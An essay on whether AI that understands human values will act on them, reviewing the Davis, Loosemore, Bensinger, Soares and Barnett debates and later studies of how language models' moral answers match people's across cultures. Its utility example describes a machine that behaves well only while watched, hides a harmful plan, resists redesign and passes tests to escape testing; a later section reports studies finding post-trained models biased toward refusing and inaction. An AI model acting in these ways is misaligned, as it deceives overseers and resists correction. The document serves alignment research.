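Davis argued roughly as follows:

1. Bostrom's superintelligence is dangerous partly because it is a master manipulator.
2. Nobody can manipulate people well without understanding what they consider moral, because someone who seems completely amoral puts others on their guard.
3. Once a machine understands morality, making it behave accordingly should pose no great technical problem.
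4. So the makers of a machine that is dangerous in this way could also make it behave morally.

The third premise is about what engineers can do. Davis did not say that a machine would become moral by itself, so the possibility of a clever villain doesn't refute him. He also thought understanding ethics was one of the easier problems in AI. Bostrom had used the difficulty of computer vision to show how hard it would be to define moral terms in code, and Davis replied that Bostrom was already assuming someone would solve vision. As a further precaution, Davis wanted robots to contain an off switch they couldn't reach, which would cut the power or set off a small grenade. In a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis*, he still disagreed with Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Russell about, among other things, how difficult it is to give an AI safe ethical principles.

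Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher at Wells College, went further and argued that a badly programmed machine would correct itself. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, attacked stories in which a superintelligence programmed to make people happy rewires their brains so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. His argument also has several steps:

1. A machine that nobody can stop must be very good at learning from evidence.
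2. It will therefore know that its own reasoning can go wrong, because its abstract concepts are vague, its probabilities contain errors and it has to cut its searches short.
3. The plan with the jars conflicts with what people mean by happiness, and the programmers would point this out.
4. To go ahead anyway, the machine would have to treat its conclusion as beyond doubt, which contradicts what it knows about itself.
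5. A machine with such a contradiction at its core would either be too confused to be dangerous or notice the problem and repair its own design.

Bill Hibbard had given Yudkowsky a similar reply in 2006. He found it absurd that a machine could be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face.

Loosemore's paper concludes that the machine would change itself "to make itself safe". *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, the version he posted on LessWrong, predicts only that the machine would become less unstable and "(probably) safer". The weaker conclusion is easier to defend, because a machine can remove a contradiction by changing either of the two things that conflict.

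### Beliefs and goals

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had answered an earlier form of Loosemore's argument in a 2013 blog post. He gave Davis a similar answer in MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. He wrote that a machine could understand human morality without becoming moral, just as a person can understand a stranger's motives without acquiring them.

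Soares argued that natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable only because it leads to reproduction, but people who learn this still want what they wanted before and don't conclude that contraception is wrong. From this example, Soares concluded that a machine able to understand its makers' intentions must also be built to pursue them.

The point is easier to see in the usual formula for a machine that maximises expected utility. It picks the action a with the highest value of:

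Σ P(outcome | a) × U(outcome)

A machine's knowledge of people affects P, the probability of each outcome, but its goal is set by U, the value it assigns to each outcome. In an invented example, U counts smiling faces. Asking people what they would enjoy produces 600 smiles, and drugging everyone produces 1,000. The machine can predict that the drugs would horrify its makers, but this affects its choice only because they might intervene. If they would stop the plan nine times in ten, leaving no smiles at all, drugging people would produce an average of 100 smiles, so the machine asks people what they would enjoy. If it finds a way to hide the plan, so that its makers would stop it only twice in ten, the average rises to 800 and the machine drugs everyone.

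In this example, the machine correctly understands what people want, and understanding them better would only help it hide the plan. It behaves well while its makers can still catch it. Soares warned that if a system knows its operators are watching and disapprove of its preferences, it may pass every test because that is the only way to leave the testing environment.

Loosemore's fourth step therefore doesn't follow for this machine. It can doubt all its beliefs, including those about smiles, without doubting that it should produce smiles, because U isn't a belief. It also has no reason to repair itself. A redesigned machine that cared about people's real happiness would produce fewer smiles, so the current one would rate the redesign as a bad outcome. Soares described the same problem in machines meant to learn their values from examples. Such a machine might remove the part of itself that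 learns, because further lessons would lead to futures it now rates poorly.

Loosemore's argument works for a value learner like Dewey's, which treats every candidate for the utility function U as a hypothesis. The programmers' horror is then evidence against the hypothesis that they wanted smiles no matter what, and a machine that ignored it would be reasoning badly. But somebody has to build the machine so that its goal depends on evidence about what people want. Loosemore assumed that an intelligent machine would already have such a goal, while Bensinger and Soares thought that giving it one was most of the work.

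In *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), the philosopher Steve Petersen tries to show that intelligence might lead a machine to act on human values. He starts from an objection he calls Hume's dilemma. If a machine changes its final goal for a reason, the standard behind that reason was its real goal all along. If it changes the goal for no reason, it hasn't learned anything. Either way, it seems nobody can learn a final goal.

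Petersen replies that people often have vague goals and make them more definite by looking for a coherent fit with everything else they believe and want. A machine told to maximise paperclips would have to do the same. It would need to decide, for example, whether staples count, and whether a clip counts if it is too flimsy to hold paper or if nobody is left to use it. To decide, it would look at why its makers wanted paperclips. Petersen also argues that a program that can be copied and modified has no sharp boundary separating it from its successors or from the people whose purposes it continues, so the machine would eventually try to reconcile everyone's goals. Petersen considers this close to ethical reasoning.

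He puts the chance that superintelligence will automatically be ethical at about 30%, because the argument requires several plausible claims to all be true. Six independent claims that are each 82% likely have about a 30% chance of all being true. He also accepts that the argument fails for a goal simple enough to specify completely in advance, such as making as many objects as possible of an exact size, shape and alloy.

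Petersen's argument is weakest where it moves from the machine's goals to its makers' goals. Learning why someone made you gives you a reason to do what they wanted only if you already care about their purposes. Natural selection shaped people to reproduce, yet people who use contraception still have coherent goals. Petersen himself cites the objection that a perfectly coherent Caligula might seek to maximise suffering.

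### A con artist, an anthropologist and an actor

A con artist who poses as a charity collector knows which causes move people, how an honest collector talks and what would make a donor suspicious. This example supports Davis's premise that manipulation requires moral understanding, but it also shows that such understanding can serve theft. It doesn't settle whether Davis was right about the engineering, because a machine's makers design it and can keep retraining it, whereas a judge who wants to reform a con artist can't adjust his brain and try again.

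An anthropologist might spend years among people whose code requires a man to avenge his murdered brother. She can predict who will seek revenge and who will feel ashamed of failing to, without believing that she must kill anyone. Yet she takes off her shoes indoors and refuses food when custom requires it, because she respects her hosts and wants them to let her stay. Her case supports Davis better than the con artist's does. One general motive, respect for her hosts, leads her to act well on much of what she knows, without a separate lesson for each custom. A machine with a similar motive could learn the details by reading. But it would still need to have that motive and to know when not to act on it, as she does when her hosts expect her to help with a killing.

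An actor who plays a kind doctor every night uses his understanding of kindness to behave kindly on stage, whatever he is like at home. If he never left the stage, his patients might not care about the difference. But the comparison assumes that the actor has wishes of his own apart from the role. The con artist also had wishes of his own before he learned how charity collectors talk. Bensinger's reply to Davis likewise assumed that a machine has a goal before it understands people.

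### When the machine gets its goal

In 2013 Bensinger had in mind a "seed AI", a fairly simple program that improves itself until it becomes superintelligent. Programmers would write its goal at the start, when neither they nor the program understood human values very well. Later the program would understand those values perfectly, but by then its original goal would direct everything it did, including how it rewrote itself.

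Bensinger objected to the obvious remedy of telling the seed to adopt human values once it is clever enough to understand them. Programmers would have to write this instruction in code, including a test for what counts as human values, before the program can understand the words. If the test were slightly wrong, the machine would accurately pursue the wrong thing. Programmers couldn't ask the finished superintelligence for a better test, because they would need the test before the superintelligence exists.

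If a machine's makers wait until it is clever and then ask it how to make it trustworthy, they have to know whether its answer is honest. In his reply for MIRI, Bensinger gave the example of a machine told to do what Gandhi would want. Programmers who write that rule before the machine is advanced have to define "Gandhi" and "preference" themselves. They could instead ask an advanced machine for the definitions, but only if they had already made it safe enough to ask.

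He also rejected the comparison with vision. The makers of a blind but intelligent machine could ask it to work on vision and easily see whether it was making progress. People disagree much more about ethics, so progress is harder to recognise. A machine that fails at ethics also doesn't become less powerful.

Pretraining reversed the order, so a language model can already continue a story about an honest pharmacist or a dishonest one when post-training begins. Soares accepted that this removes one reason for pessimism. He agreed, in a passage that Matthew Barnett later quoted, that a language model isn't a simple seed that has grown up with very little exposure to humanity.

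This supports Davis's third premise. The makers no longer have to define honesty in terms of memory registers. They can show the model examples of honest replies, or ask for honesty in plain English, and rely on what it has already learned. They can also ask it for advice while it is still too weak to do much harm by deceiving them, and check at least part of what it tells them.

Even after the reversal, a model's beliefs don't determine its goals. Suppose developers reward an assistant for telling customers that a medicine has side effects. The assistant will earn the reward whether it wants to be honest or wants to say whatever the developers approve of. These aims will lead to different replies only when the developers can't tell whether a reply is true. A model that had never read about people might have been unable to represent either aim, but pretraining makes both available. An assistant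 may also have neither aim, if its conduct comes from many habits that don't add up to one goal. The formula with U may then describe the assistant poorly, which would weaken the pessimists' argument as well as Loosemore's.

Loosemore had expected something like this. He thought the frightening stories applied to machines that reason by logic from explicitly stated goals. He preferred designs in which many small elements influence one another, as in neural networks, and a machine's motives depend on a large amount of context instead of one statement that could be wrong. He noted that nobody had built a generally intelligent machine of the logical kind, while about seven billion people already had intelligence of the other kind. Language models are much closer to the design he preferred. But some people are con artists, so this kind of design doesn't guarantee good motives.

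### What GPT-4 was evidence of

In 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 could answer many ethical questions reasonably and usually did what its users meant. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argued that Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger should therefore see alignment (getting AI to do what its makers intend) as easier than they had thought.

He was careful about what he attributed to them. He did not say that they had expected AI to lack an understanding of human values, and he agreed that they had always seen an extra difficulty in getting AI to care. According to Barnett, they had made two predictions:

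- It would be hard to specify a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does.
- It would also be hard to get an AI to care about maximising that function.

Barnett thought GPT-4 counted against the first prediction. His argument depends on the difference between understanding values and specifying them. A machine that only understands them might lie or say nothing when someone asks whether an outcome is good. GPT-4 answers the question in words that people can read and a programmer can pass to another program. He expected people would soon be able to use a successor's answers as an adequate "human value function". He did not claim GPT-4 cared about human values.

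Barnett cited Yudkowsky's essay about a genie who gets your mother out of a burning building by throwing her out of it as evidence of what the three had predicted. He also cited a 2017 talk in which Soares described the enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which keeps filling a cauldron until the room floods, as a "pretty realistic" portrayal of AI. Barnett read Bensinger's 2013 post the same way. In his reading, the programmers in that post wrote the wrong goal, and the machine cares too much about it.

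Yudkowsky replied that at no point since 1996 had he thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He said MIRI had always been talking about getting values into an AI's preferences, not its predictions. The complexity of human wishes mattered, he said, because it made what had to go into those preferences complex. He compared better predictions to smoother ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine, which might be useful but don't bring the machine much closer to working.

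Barnett replied that he had explicitly disowned the claim Yudkowsky was rebutting. Soares's 2015 paper supports both of them on the historical question. It says that understanding people's intentions is not enough, which is what Yudkowsky said MIRI had always held. It also says that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human is "no easy task", which is close to Barnett's first prediction. GPT-4 made the extraction look easier, at least for everyday questions.

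Barnett also quoted one of Yudkowsky's colleagues, who conceded that neither of the two had expected AI to handle language so well before it could match people at science in general. Barnett guessed that they had expected this ability to arrive too late to help. Bensinger admitted in the discussion that MIRI should have been more explicit about "inner alignment", which concerns whether a trained system has the goal that its training was supposed to give it.

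Bensinger's main objection was that a source of good answers doesn't solve anything until someone can make a powerful AI act on them. He pointed out that a very short program could dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answers what is good, and nobody thinks this solves part of the problem. Another participant replied that a stranger on the telephone is slow and doesn't know the situation, whereas a language model could be part of the system that makes the decision and know everything that system knows.

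Bensinger also explained why he expected preferences to be harder to instil than knowledge. When an AI has false beliefs, its predictions fail and reality "bites back", but an AI with bad preferences can be just as good at astrophysics as one with good preferences. A critic answered that developers can penalise bad conduct in training as easily as bad predictions. Bensinger replied with the example of an AI that wants only to calculate digits of pi and believes that pleasing its programmers will help. It would earn the same rewards as an AI with the intended goal, so training could not select for that goal.

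Whether training would produce such an AI depends partly on which goals are simplest for it to acquire. One participant in the discussion under Barnett's post argued that a better model of the world makes every goal simpler to describe, including bad ones, so only the difference in description length between goals matters. Suppose that describing "be honest" takes 1,020 bits before pretraining and "please the raters" takes 1,018, and that each extra bit halves a goal's chances. The odds then favour pleasing the raters by four to one. If pretraining shortens the descriptions to 20 and 18 bits, the odds stay the same. If it shortens the description of honesty by more than the other, honesty becomes more likely than before. Nobody in the exchange had a measurement showing which happens.

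The accuracy of a language model's judgements also matters more when a machine uses them to search for the highest-scoring plan. Suppose the model badly misjudges one plan in 10,000. A person who asks it about ten plans has about a 0.1% chance of getting a bad judgement. A machine that scores a million plans will get about 100, and if some of those give very high scores to terrible plans, it will choose one of them. Barnett thought it unreasonable to demand better judgement than a human's, and noted that Yudkowsky's essay about the genie seemed to require only the judgements an ordinary person would make. That is a fair reply about the history, but judgement that is good enough for giving advice may not be good enough to define a goal for a much more powerful machine to maximise.

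### The argument since 2025

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI made with anything like current techniques will acquire strange drives that happened to earn rewards in training. A superintelligence with such drives would pursue a future that does not include us. This version of the argument no longer depends on a programmer writing the wrong goal at the start, because the drives develop during training. It also holds even if the machine fully understands that people would object.

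The book, like Soares's 2015 paper, relies on a comparison with natural selection, which favoured reproduction but produced people who want many other things. Will MacAskill, a philosopher who reviewed the book, thought the comparison informative in some ways but of limited value. One important difference is that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so natural selection could not make them desire it. A pretrained model already has concepts of honesty and kindness when its developers start to shape its conduct. This makes human-like motives easier to produce than the comparison suggests, though training could also draw on the model's concepts of flattery and fraud.

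The forecast is also hard to check in advance. In 2023 Yudkowsky explained his failure to foresee GPT-4 by saying that the steps along the way are harder to predict than the endpoint. If so, an assistant's behavior, good or bad, is only weak evidence about whether his view of superintelligence is correct.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* gives the pessimists a different reply, accepting that AI may have alien motives but denying that this must be disastrous. It argues that strange motives are dangerous in a machine that pursues its own long-term aims extremely hard, but that slightly flawed human motives are dangerous there too. Developers don't need to build such a machine. They can aim for AI that follows instructions safely, which leaves more room for error because the AI's values don't have to be good enough to decide the whole future.

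This is close to Davis's original position, since he too asked only for a minimal standard. It also resembles the anthropologist's respect for her hosts, which makes her a good guest even though she doesn't share their values. An assistant with peculiar drives could be safe in the same way if its disposition to follow instructions safely overrides those drives whenever they conflict, even when it could disobey undetected.

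## What language models know about human values, and whose values these are

Both sides in the argument about GPT-4 accepted that it could answer everyday moral questions sensibly. Researchers have since measured how closely language models' answers match people's, and which people they match. Most of these studies tested assistants, which will give a number from 1 to 10 when asked. But an assistant's answers depend on its post-training as well as the text it was pretrained on. Researchers can find out what a model learns from text alone only by testing a base model, which is hard to question because it may continue the questionnaire instead of answering it.

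### Delphi and the early benchmarks

In 2020 and 2021, several groups collected moral judgements to train and test language models. *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) describes the main collections. ETHICS contains clear-cut scenarios labelled "ethical" or "unethical". Social-Chem-101 pairs actions with rules of thumb. For Moral Stories, paid contributors wrote seven-sentence stories that included a moral and an immoral action, rather like *Goofus and Gallant*. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI combined these and two other collections into a "moral textbook customized for machines" and used it to train a system called Delphi.

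Delphi gave verdicts on short descriptions in ordinary English. Its verdict was "It's wrong" for killing a bear, okay for killing a bear to save your child, and wrong for exploding a nuclear bomb to save your child. The web-mining programs of the previous decade could not have handled such combinations. However, Delphi was trained on many labelled judgements, so its answers don't show how much of this ability a model learns from ordinary text.

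Talat and colleagues objected that many of Delphi's verdicts weren't moral ones. Delphi gave the answer "It's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, and the same "you shouldn't" for drinking coffee if you're Mormon and if you're pregnant. The Moral Choice Machine had mixed prudence with morality in the same way when it advised against eating dirt.

Talat and colleagues objected mainly that Delphi's makers called it a model of descriptive ethics, which reports what people think, while its output told people what to do. If 60% of people object to something, a survey can report that figure, but a system that answers "It's wrong" leaves out the other 40%. An earlier version of the critique, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), compares treating collective opinion as a moral answer to a contest in which a crowd guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess was nearly right, but only because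 the ox had an actual weight. The people who labelled the data were also mostly white Americans, so at best Delphi could reproduce that group's opinions at that time. Talat and colleagues concluded that any such model is "unsafe at any accuracy".

That conclusion is about using a model as a judge. A model might still be a good source of information about what people think, which is all that a value learner of Dewey's type would need from it. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) separates the two with an analogy from arithmetic. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers would repeat their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller. It would be very good at predicting people, but nobody would call it good at mathematics.

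### Advice and prediction

Danica Dillion and colleagues compared advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with advice from Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the Ethicist column for the *New York Times*. According to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, 900 people recruited online rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that a crowd worker who reads quickly might have trouble accepting an answer Appiah had thought about for a long time.

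Good writing also raises ratings like these. In an earlier experiment, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 299 American adults rate moral evaluations written by GPT-4 and by undergraduates, without knowing the source of each. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes GPT-4's better ratings to its style. The same doubt applies to the comparison with Appiah, although he writes much better than most undergraduates.

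Tests of how well a model predicts what people will say are easier to interpret. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), the assistant GPT-4.5 estimated how appropriate Americans would find 555 everyday scenarios. Its estimates explained 89% of the variance in the average ratings, a correlation of about 0.94. It also did better than individual people, which is not very surprising, because hardly anyone's own sense of what is proper matches the national average, and the model was trained on text by millions of people.

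Assistants also do well on some harder questions. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) describes cases in which someone has to decide whether to report a crime, and varies how serious the crime is and how close the person is to the offender. Every tested model's decisions followed human judgements closely. The researchers also compared the moral considerations behind the decisions, and found strong agreement on some values and weaker agreement on others. So a model can predict what people would decide without weighing the moral considerations as they do.

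Some apparent agreement comes from the way researchers ask. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's answers to moral dilemmas, and concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements could not be upheld. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) mentions that researchers often read a model's answer from the probabilities it gives to the first word of its reply, and that in assistants these probabilities often don't match the answer the model goes on to write.

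### Biases that people don't share

Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder looked for inconsistencies of this type in four experiments, published in PNAS in 2025. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes all four. The first compared four assistants (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1) with 285 Americans on 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems about cooperation, such as saving water in a drought. The assistants endorsed altruistic choices more often than people did. In the dilemmas, they were also more likely than people to recommend doing nothing, even when acting would help more people.

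In the second experiment, with 474 new participants, the researchers reworded the dilemmas so that "yes" and "no" swapped meanings. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* reports that most of the models leaned towards "no" with either wording, and that people did not. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an example in which you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. The typical model answers "no" when asked whether you leave the call to help, and also when asked whether you stay on the call instead of helping.

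A hypothetical example shows why this is a fault rather than an unusual opinion. If 60% of people say yes to leaving the call, about 40% should say yes to staying on it, for a total of about 100%. A model that outputs "yes" 30% of the time for each question has a total of only 60%, and its advice depends on which question the user typed.

The third experiment found the same two biases in everyday dilemmas from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. The fourth compared versions of Llama 3.1. The chat version had both biases, but the base model and a version trained on data from psychology experiments had neither. Maier concluded that training the model to be a well-behaved chatbot had introduced them.

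This is among the few studies that directly compare pretraining alone with pretraining plus post-training, and it found that post-training made the answers less like people's. But a base model's answers are noisy, so a small bias would be hard to see in them. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) studied irrational tendencies in decision-making more generally and traced them mainly to pretraining. Both results could be right, since developers might accidentally reward a habit of saying "no", while other biases are common in the text that people write.

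### What reading alone provides

To get a moral judgement from a base model, researchers usually give it an unfinished sentence and compare the probabilities of possible next words. For example, they can check whether "wrong" is more probable than "acceptable" after "Stealing medicine from a pharmacy is morally". They can also examine the network's internals.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) examined seven base models using moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into a few types, such as care, fairness and loyalty. For each of five types, the researchers looked for a direction in the model's internal numbers that separated text expressing that concern from other text. They found one in all 35 combinations of model and type. The standard was fairly low, because a direction could pass if it ranked a random pair of texts correctly a little over 55% of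 the time, when guessing would get 50%. Still, nobody had trained these models to tell fairness from loyalty. Post-training changed these distinctions, but they were already present in the base models.

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) provides similar evidence. It examines attention heads, the small components of a network that carry information from one word to another. In the four smallest models tested, post-training reduced the heads' combined effect on moral sentences by 13% to 48%, but barely changed how the effect was divided among them. However, a large effect doesn't identify a part of the network that deals with morality, because in a small Llama base model with 512 heads, almost every head affected the moral sentences more than the descriptive ones used for comparison.

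Base models also partly mix up different kinds of goodness. *Value Entanglement* (2026) reports that the internal signals for moral, grammatical and economic goodness overlap in both base models and assistants. This isn't surprising in models trained on English, which uses "good" for deeds, grammar and prices. In practice, a model might represent a kind act as slightly less kind when the account of it is badly spelled.

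Like the word vectors that Caliskan and colleagues tested, these models learned from text that nobody had prepared for them. But a model may distinguish fairness from loyalty well and still be wrong about how much Kenyans or Swedes care about either. Checking that requires comparing the model's answers with survey results.

### The average answer and the spread of answers

Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, made this comparison with the World Values Survey, which puts the same questions to people in many countries. Each model received a description of a real respondent in about 60 words, such as a traditional, trusting, 68-year-old Roman Catholic man from Australia, and had to predict his answer. The test covered six questions, twelve countries and 10,000 answers. Besides counting correct predictions, Ziaei measured how much of the variety in people's answers survived:

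σᵣ = standard deviation of the model's answers / standard deviation of people's answers

A value of 1 means that the model's answers vary as much as people's, and 0 means that it gives everyone the same answer.

One survey question is whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). GPT-4o's predictions did not vary within any country. Predicting "never" for everyone is right 79% of the time. But the average answer in Kenya is 3.44, with a standard deviation of 2.95, so many Kenyans chose answers well above 1. The average is 2.31 in Bangladesh and 2.23 in Nigeria.

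A simplified, invented population shows how accuracy and variety come apart. Suppose that 80 of 100 people answer 1 and the other 20 answer 6. Their average is 2, and the standard deviation is also 2. Here are three ways a model could predict their answers:

| Model's predictions | Correct predictions | Average | σᵣ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for everyone | 80% | 1 | 0 |
| 2 for everyone | 0% | 2 | 0 |
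| 1 for a random 80 people, 6 for the other 20 | about 68% | 2 | 1 |

The model in the second row gets the average exactly right with an answer that nobody gave. The model in the third row describes the population perfectly, but it scores lower than the model in the first row, which leaves out the minority. Anyone who trains or chooses models by the number of correct predictions will therefore tend to end up with the first-row model.

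Most people would want an assistant to say that wife-beating is never justified, whoever asks. GPT-4o's answer is better moral advice than the average Kenyan's, but it is false as a description of what Kenyans think. A charity that used it to plan a campaign against domestic violence would conclude that nobody needed persuading. The two uses need different answers, which is the distinction Talat and colleagues draw between judging and describing. The answer would also mislead a value learner such as Russell's, which was meant to keep asking while it was uncertain. A source that shows unanimity where people disagree would make it stop asking too early.

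Ziaei also followed one model through its training. The base model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network), gave answers that varied more than people's, with a σᵣ of 1.22. The first stage of post-training, in which the model learns from sample replies, cut this to 0.59. Accuracy rose only slightly, from 50.3% to 51.2%. Always giving each question's most common answer would have scored 52.6%, so neither version made enough use of the personal descriptions to beat that rule.

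In the base model, the variety was about the same for Western and non-Western countries, at 1.21 and 1.22. After the first stage of post-training, it fell to 0.81 for Western countries and 0.43 for non-Western ones. This suggests that the tendency to treat all Nigerians, for example, as alike comes less from the pretraining text than from post-training. But some of the base model's variety is probably noise. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) reports that base models gave far more invalid answers to survey questions than assistants did, and that their valid answers were less stable. It cautions against reading much into base models' answers.

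Assistants may still have information about minority views. When Ziaei asked GPT-4o what share of such people would choose each answer, and then drew answers at random from those shares, σᵣ for the question about wife-beating rose from 0 to 1.02. On the importance of family, where nearly everyone agrees, the same method produced twice as much disagreement as really exists. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) also found that models came fairly close to the real spread of answers in American opinion polls when they stated a whole distribution, but produced far too little spread when they answered as one respondent at a time.

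The loss of variety appears within small groups too. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) divided Americans into many subgroups and looked at opinions on abortion within each. In the real survey, more than 95% of people gave the same answer in 40% of the subgroups. In the answers that GPT-4 and a large Llama model produced, agreement was that high in 80% of the subgroups.

### When people disagree about a dilemma

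The survey questions are broad, but the pattern also holds for particular quarrels. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, collected 1,618 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum, with 51,776 verdicts from commenters. Language models have read a lot of Reddit, so the researchers had each dilemma rewritten and kept only those that GPT-4o-mini no longer recognised as coming from the forum. They then asked ten models for as many verdicts on each dilemma as people had given, and calculated:

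Δ = | share of people who found the conduct acceptable − share of model verdicts that did |

If 55% of commenters side with a woman who refused to pay for her brother's degree, and a model sides with her 90% of the time, the gap between them, Δ, is 0.35. Over all dilemmas, the average gap was 0.25 for the GPT models and 0.28 for the Claude models. The models matched the commenters well where at least 90% of commenters agreed. Where commenters split almost evenly, the average gap for the GPT models grew to about 0.34, usually because the models kept answering "acceptable". Russo and colleagues point out that these are probably the cases where people most want advice, since few people need to ask when the answer is obvious.

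The models' reasons were also less varied. Russo and colleagues sorted the values mentioned in the explanations into 60 groups. The ten most common made up 81.6% of the models' mentions but only 35.2% of people's. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions, compared with 5.5% of people's. Nine of the ten most common values were the same for models and people, but the models relied on them much more heavily. Giving the models sets of values that people tend to bring up on each topic narrowed the gap considerably, which again suggests that the models had learned the values they left out.

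### Which people the answers resemble

Rzepka and Araki expected that a machine would learn the majority's values from reading, Riedl expected it to learn those of the culture that produced the stories, and Davis wanted it to follow admired individuals. Early measurements of language models matched none of these views well. Ziaei recalls two from 2023. Shibani Santurkar and colleagues found that models trained on human feedback leaned to the left of American demographic groups and reflected the views of people over 65 poorly. Esin Durmus and colleagues found that models' answers to international surveys were most like those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Others, including Mohammad Atari and colleagues, described the models as WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic).

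Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, asked which people within Europe the models resemble. They put 47 questions from the European Social Survey to ten assistants from OpenAI, Anthropic, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek, and compared the answers with those of 50,116 people in 30 countries. For each question, the score is:

1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of possible answers

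The assistants' answers were closest to those of Swedes and furthest from those of Bulgarians, with a gap of about 0.09 between the two countries' similarity scores. Each step of difference on a five-point scale lowers the score by 0.2, so that gap would be a little under half a step per question. Across all 30 countries combined, the answers were closer to those of richer, more educated and less religious people. The gap between Protestants and both Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians was 0.051. People with doctorates scored noticeably higher than people with master's degrees.

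People with doctorates are a small minority everywhere, so the assistants have not simply learned the majority's values, even though they exaggerate majorities when predicting other people's answers. Reweighting the national samples to make them similar in age, income and other traits barely reduced the differences between countries. Models from different companies, including DeepSeek, also showed a similar pattern, so the developer's home country doesn't seem to explain the pattern.

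The evidence is mixed for the obvious explanation, that educated people write more of the text. Wightman and colleagues suggest it as a reason, and they found that the heaviest internet users scored above average. But people who spend little or no time online did too, which is hard to explain that way. All ten models were assistants, so the study can't separate the effect of pretraining from that of post-training.

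The score can favor models that choose middle answers. On a five-point scale, a model that always picks the middle answer cannot score below 0.6 on any question, while one that picks an answer at either end can score as low as 0.2. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest overall score of the ten models, 0.745, and was one of two that tended to choose the middle. Wightman and colleagues found that this tendency mostly did not explain the differences between groups, but it does make the overall ranking a poor guide to which model shares people's values.

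### How much models know about other cultures

An assistant whose own opinions resemble those of Swedes could still predict what Bulgarians think. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) tested this in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*. They used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies had rated 15 behaviours, such as laughing, kissing and reading a newspaper, in each of 10 situations. Four assistants (GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) estimated each society's average rating for each combination of behaviour and situation.

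The differences the models estimated between societies were less than half as large as the real ones. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour. The correlation between their estimates and the survey averages, calculated across societies for each scenario, averaged only 0.23 to 0.33. They did best on kissing and flirting, and worst on ordinary behaviour like talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more openly about cultural differences in what counts as vulgar. That fits what Riedl noticed about stories, because few people would write down when it is acceptable to read a newspaper.

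GPT-4.5's correlation of 0.94 for the United States is very different, but it comes from another task. A model can predict American ratings by knowing things like that laughing is fine at a party and wrong at a funeral, which is true almost everywhere. To predict the differences between societies, it has to know whether people mind laughter at a funeral more in one country than in another. A high score on the first task is therefore weak evidence that a model can do the second.

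When Eriksson and colleagues left out the name of the society, three of the four assistants gave ratings closest to those they had given for the United States, and for the other the United States came second. But these ratings were not especially close to Americans' own survey answers, which ranked between 4th and 24th in closeness among the 90 societies, depending on the model. A model trained on stories from many cultures seems to end up with a blend of views that no society holds.

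### Asking in another language

If a model learned Arab norms from Arabic text and American norms from English text, asking in Arabic might bring out the Arab norms. Eriksson and colleagues tried this with 16 societies, using the survey's own translations. It helped a little. The assistants' answers had varied too little between societies, and asking in the local language removed between 22% and 69% of that shortfall, depending on the assistant. But the larger differences were not always more accurate. People in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same Arabic questionnaire differently, and none of the four assistants reproduced that difference in either language.

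Other studies found the same unevenness. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of LLM-based Public Opinion Simulation* (2025) tested whether models predicted Chinese public opinion better when prompted in Chinese than in English. Prompting in Chinese helped most models on questions about capitalism and some on individualism, but it did not help consistently overall, and it helped DeepSeek's model little. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that models' moral judgements changed systematically with the language of the question. English generally gave the best results, even when the researchers compared each language's answers with judgements from its own speakers.

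A user can therefore get a different verdict on the same dilemma in Chinese than in English, and the Chinese verdict may be further from what Chinese speakers think. Asking in a particular language doesn't reliably produce answers that reflect the culture of its speakers.

### Imitating particular people

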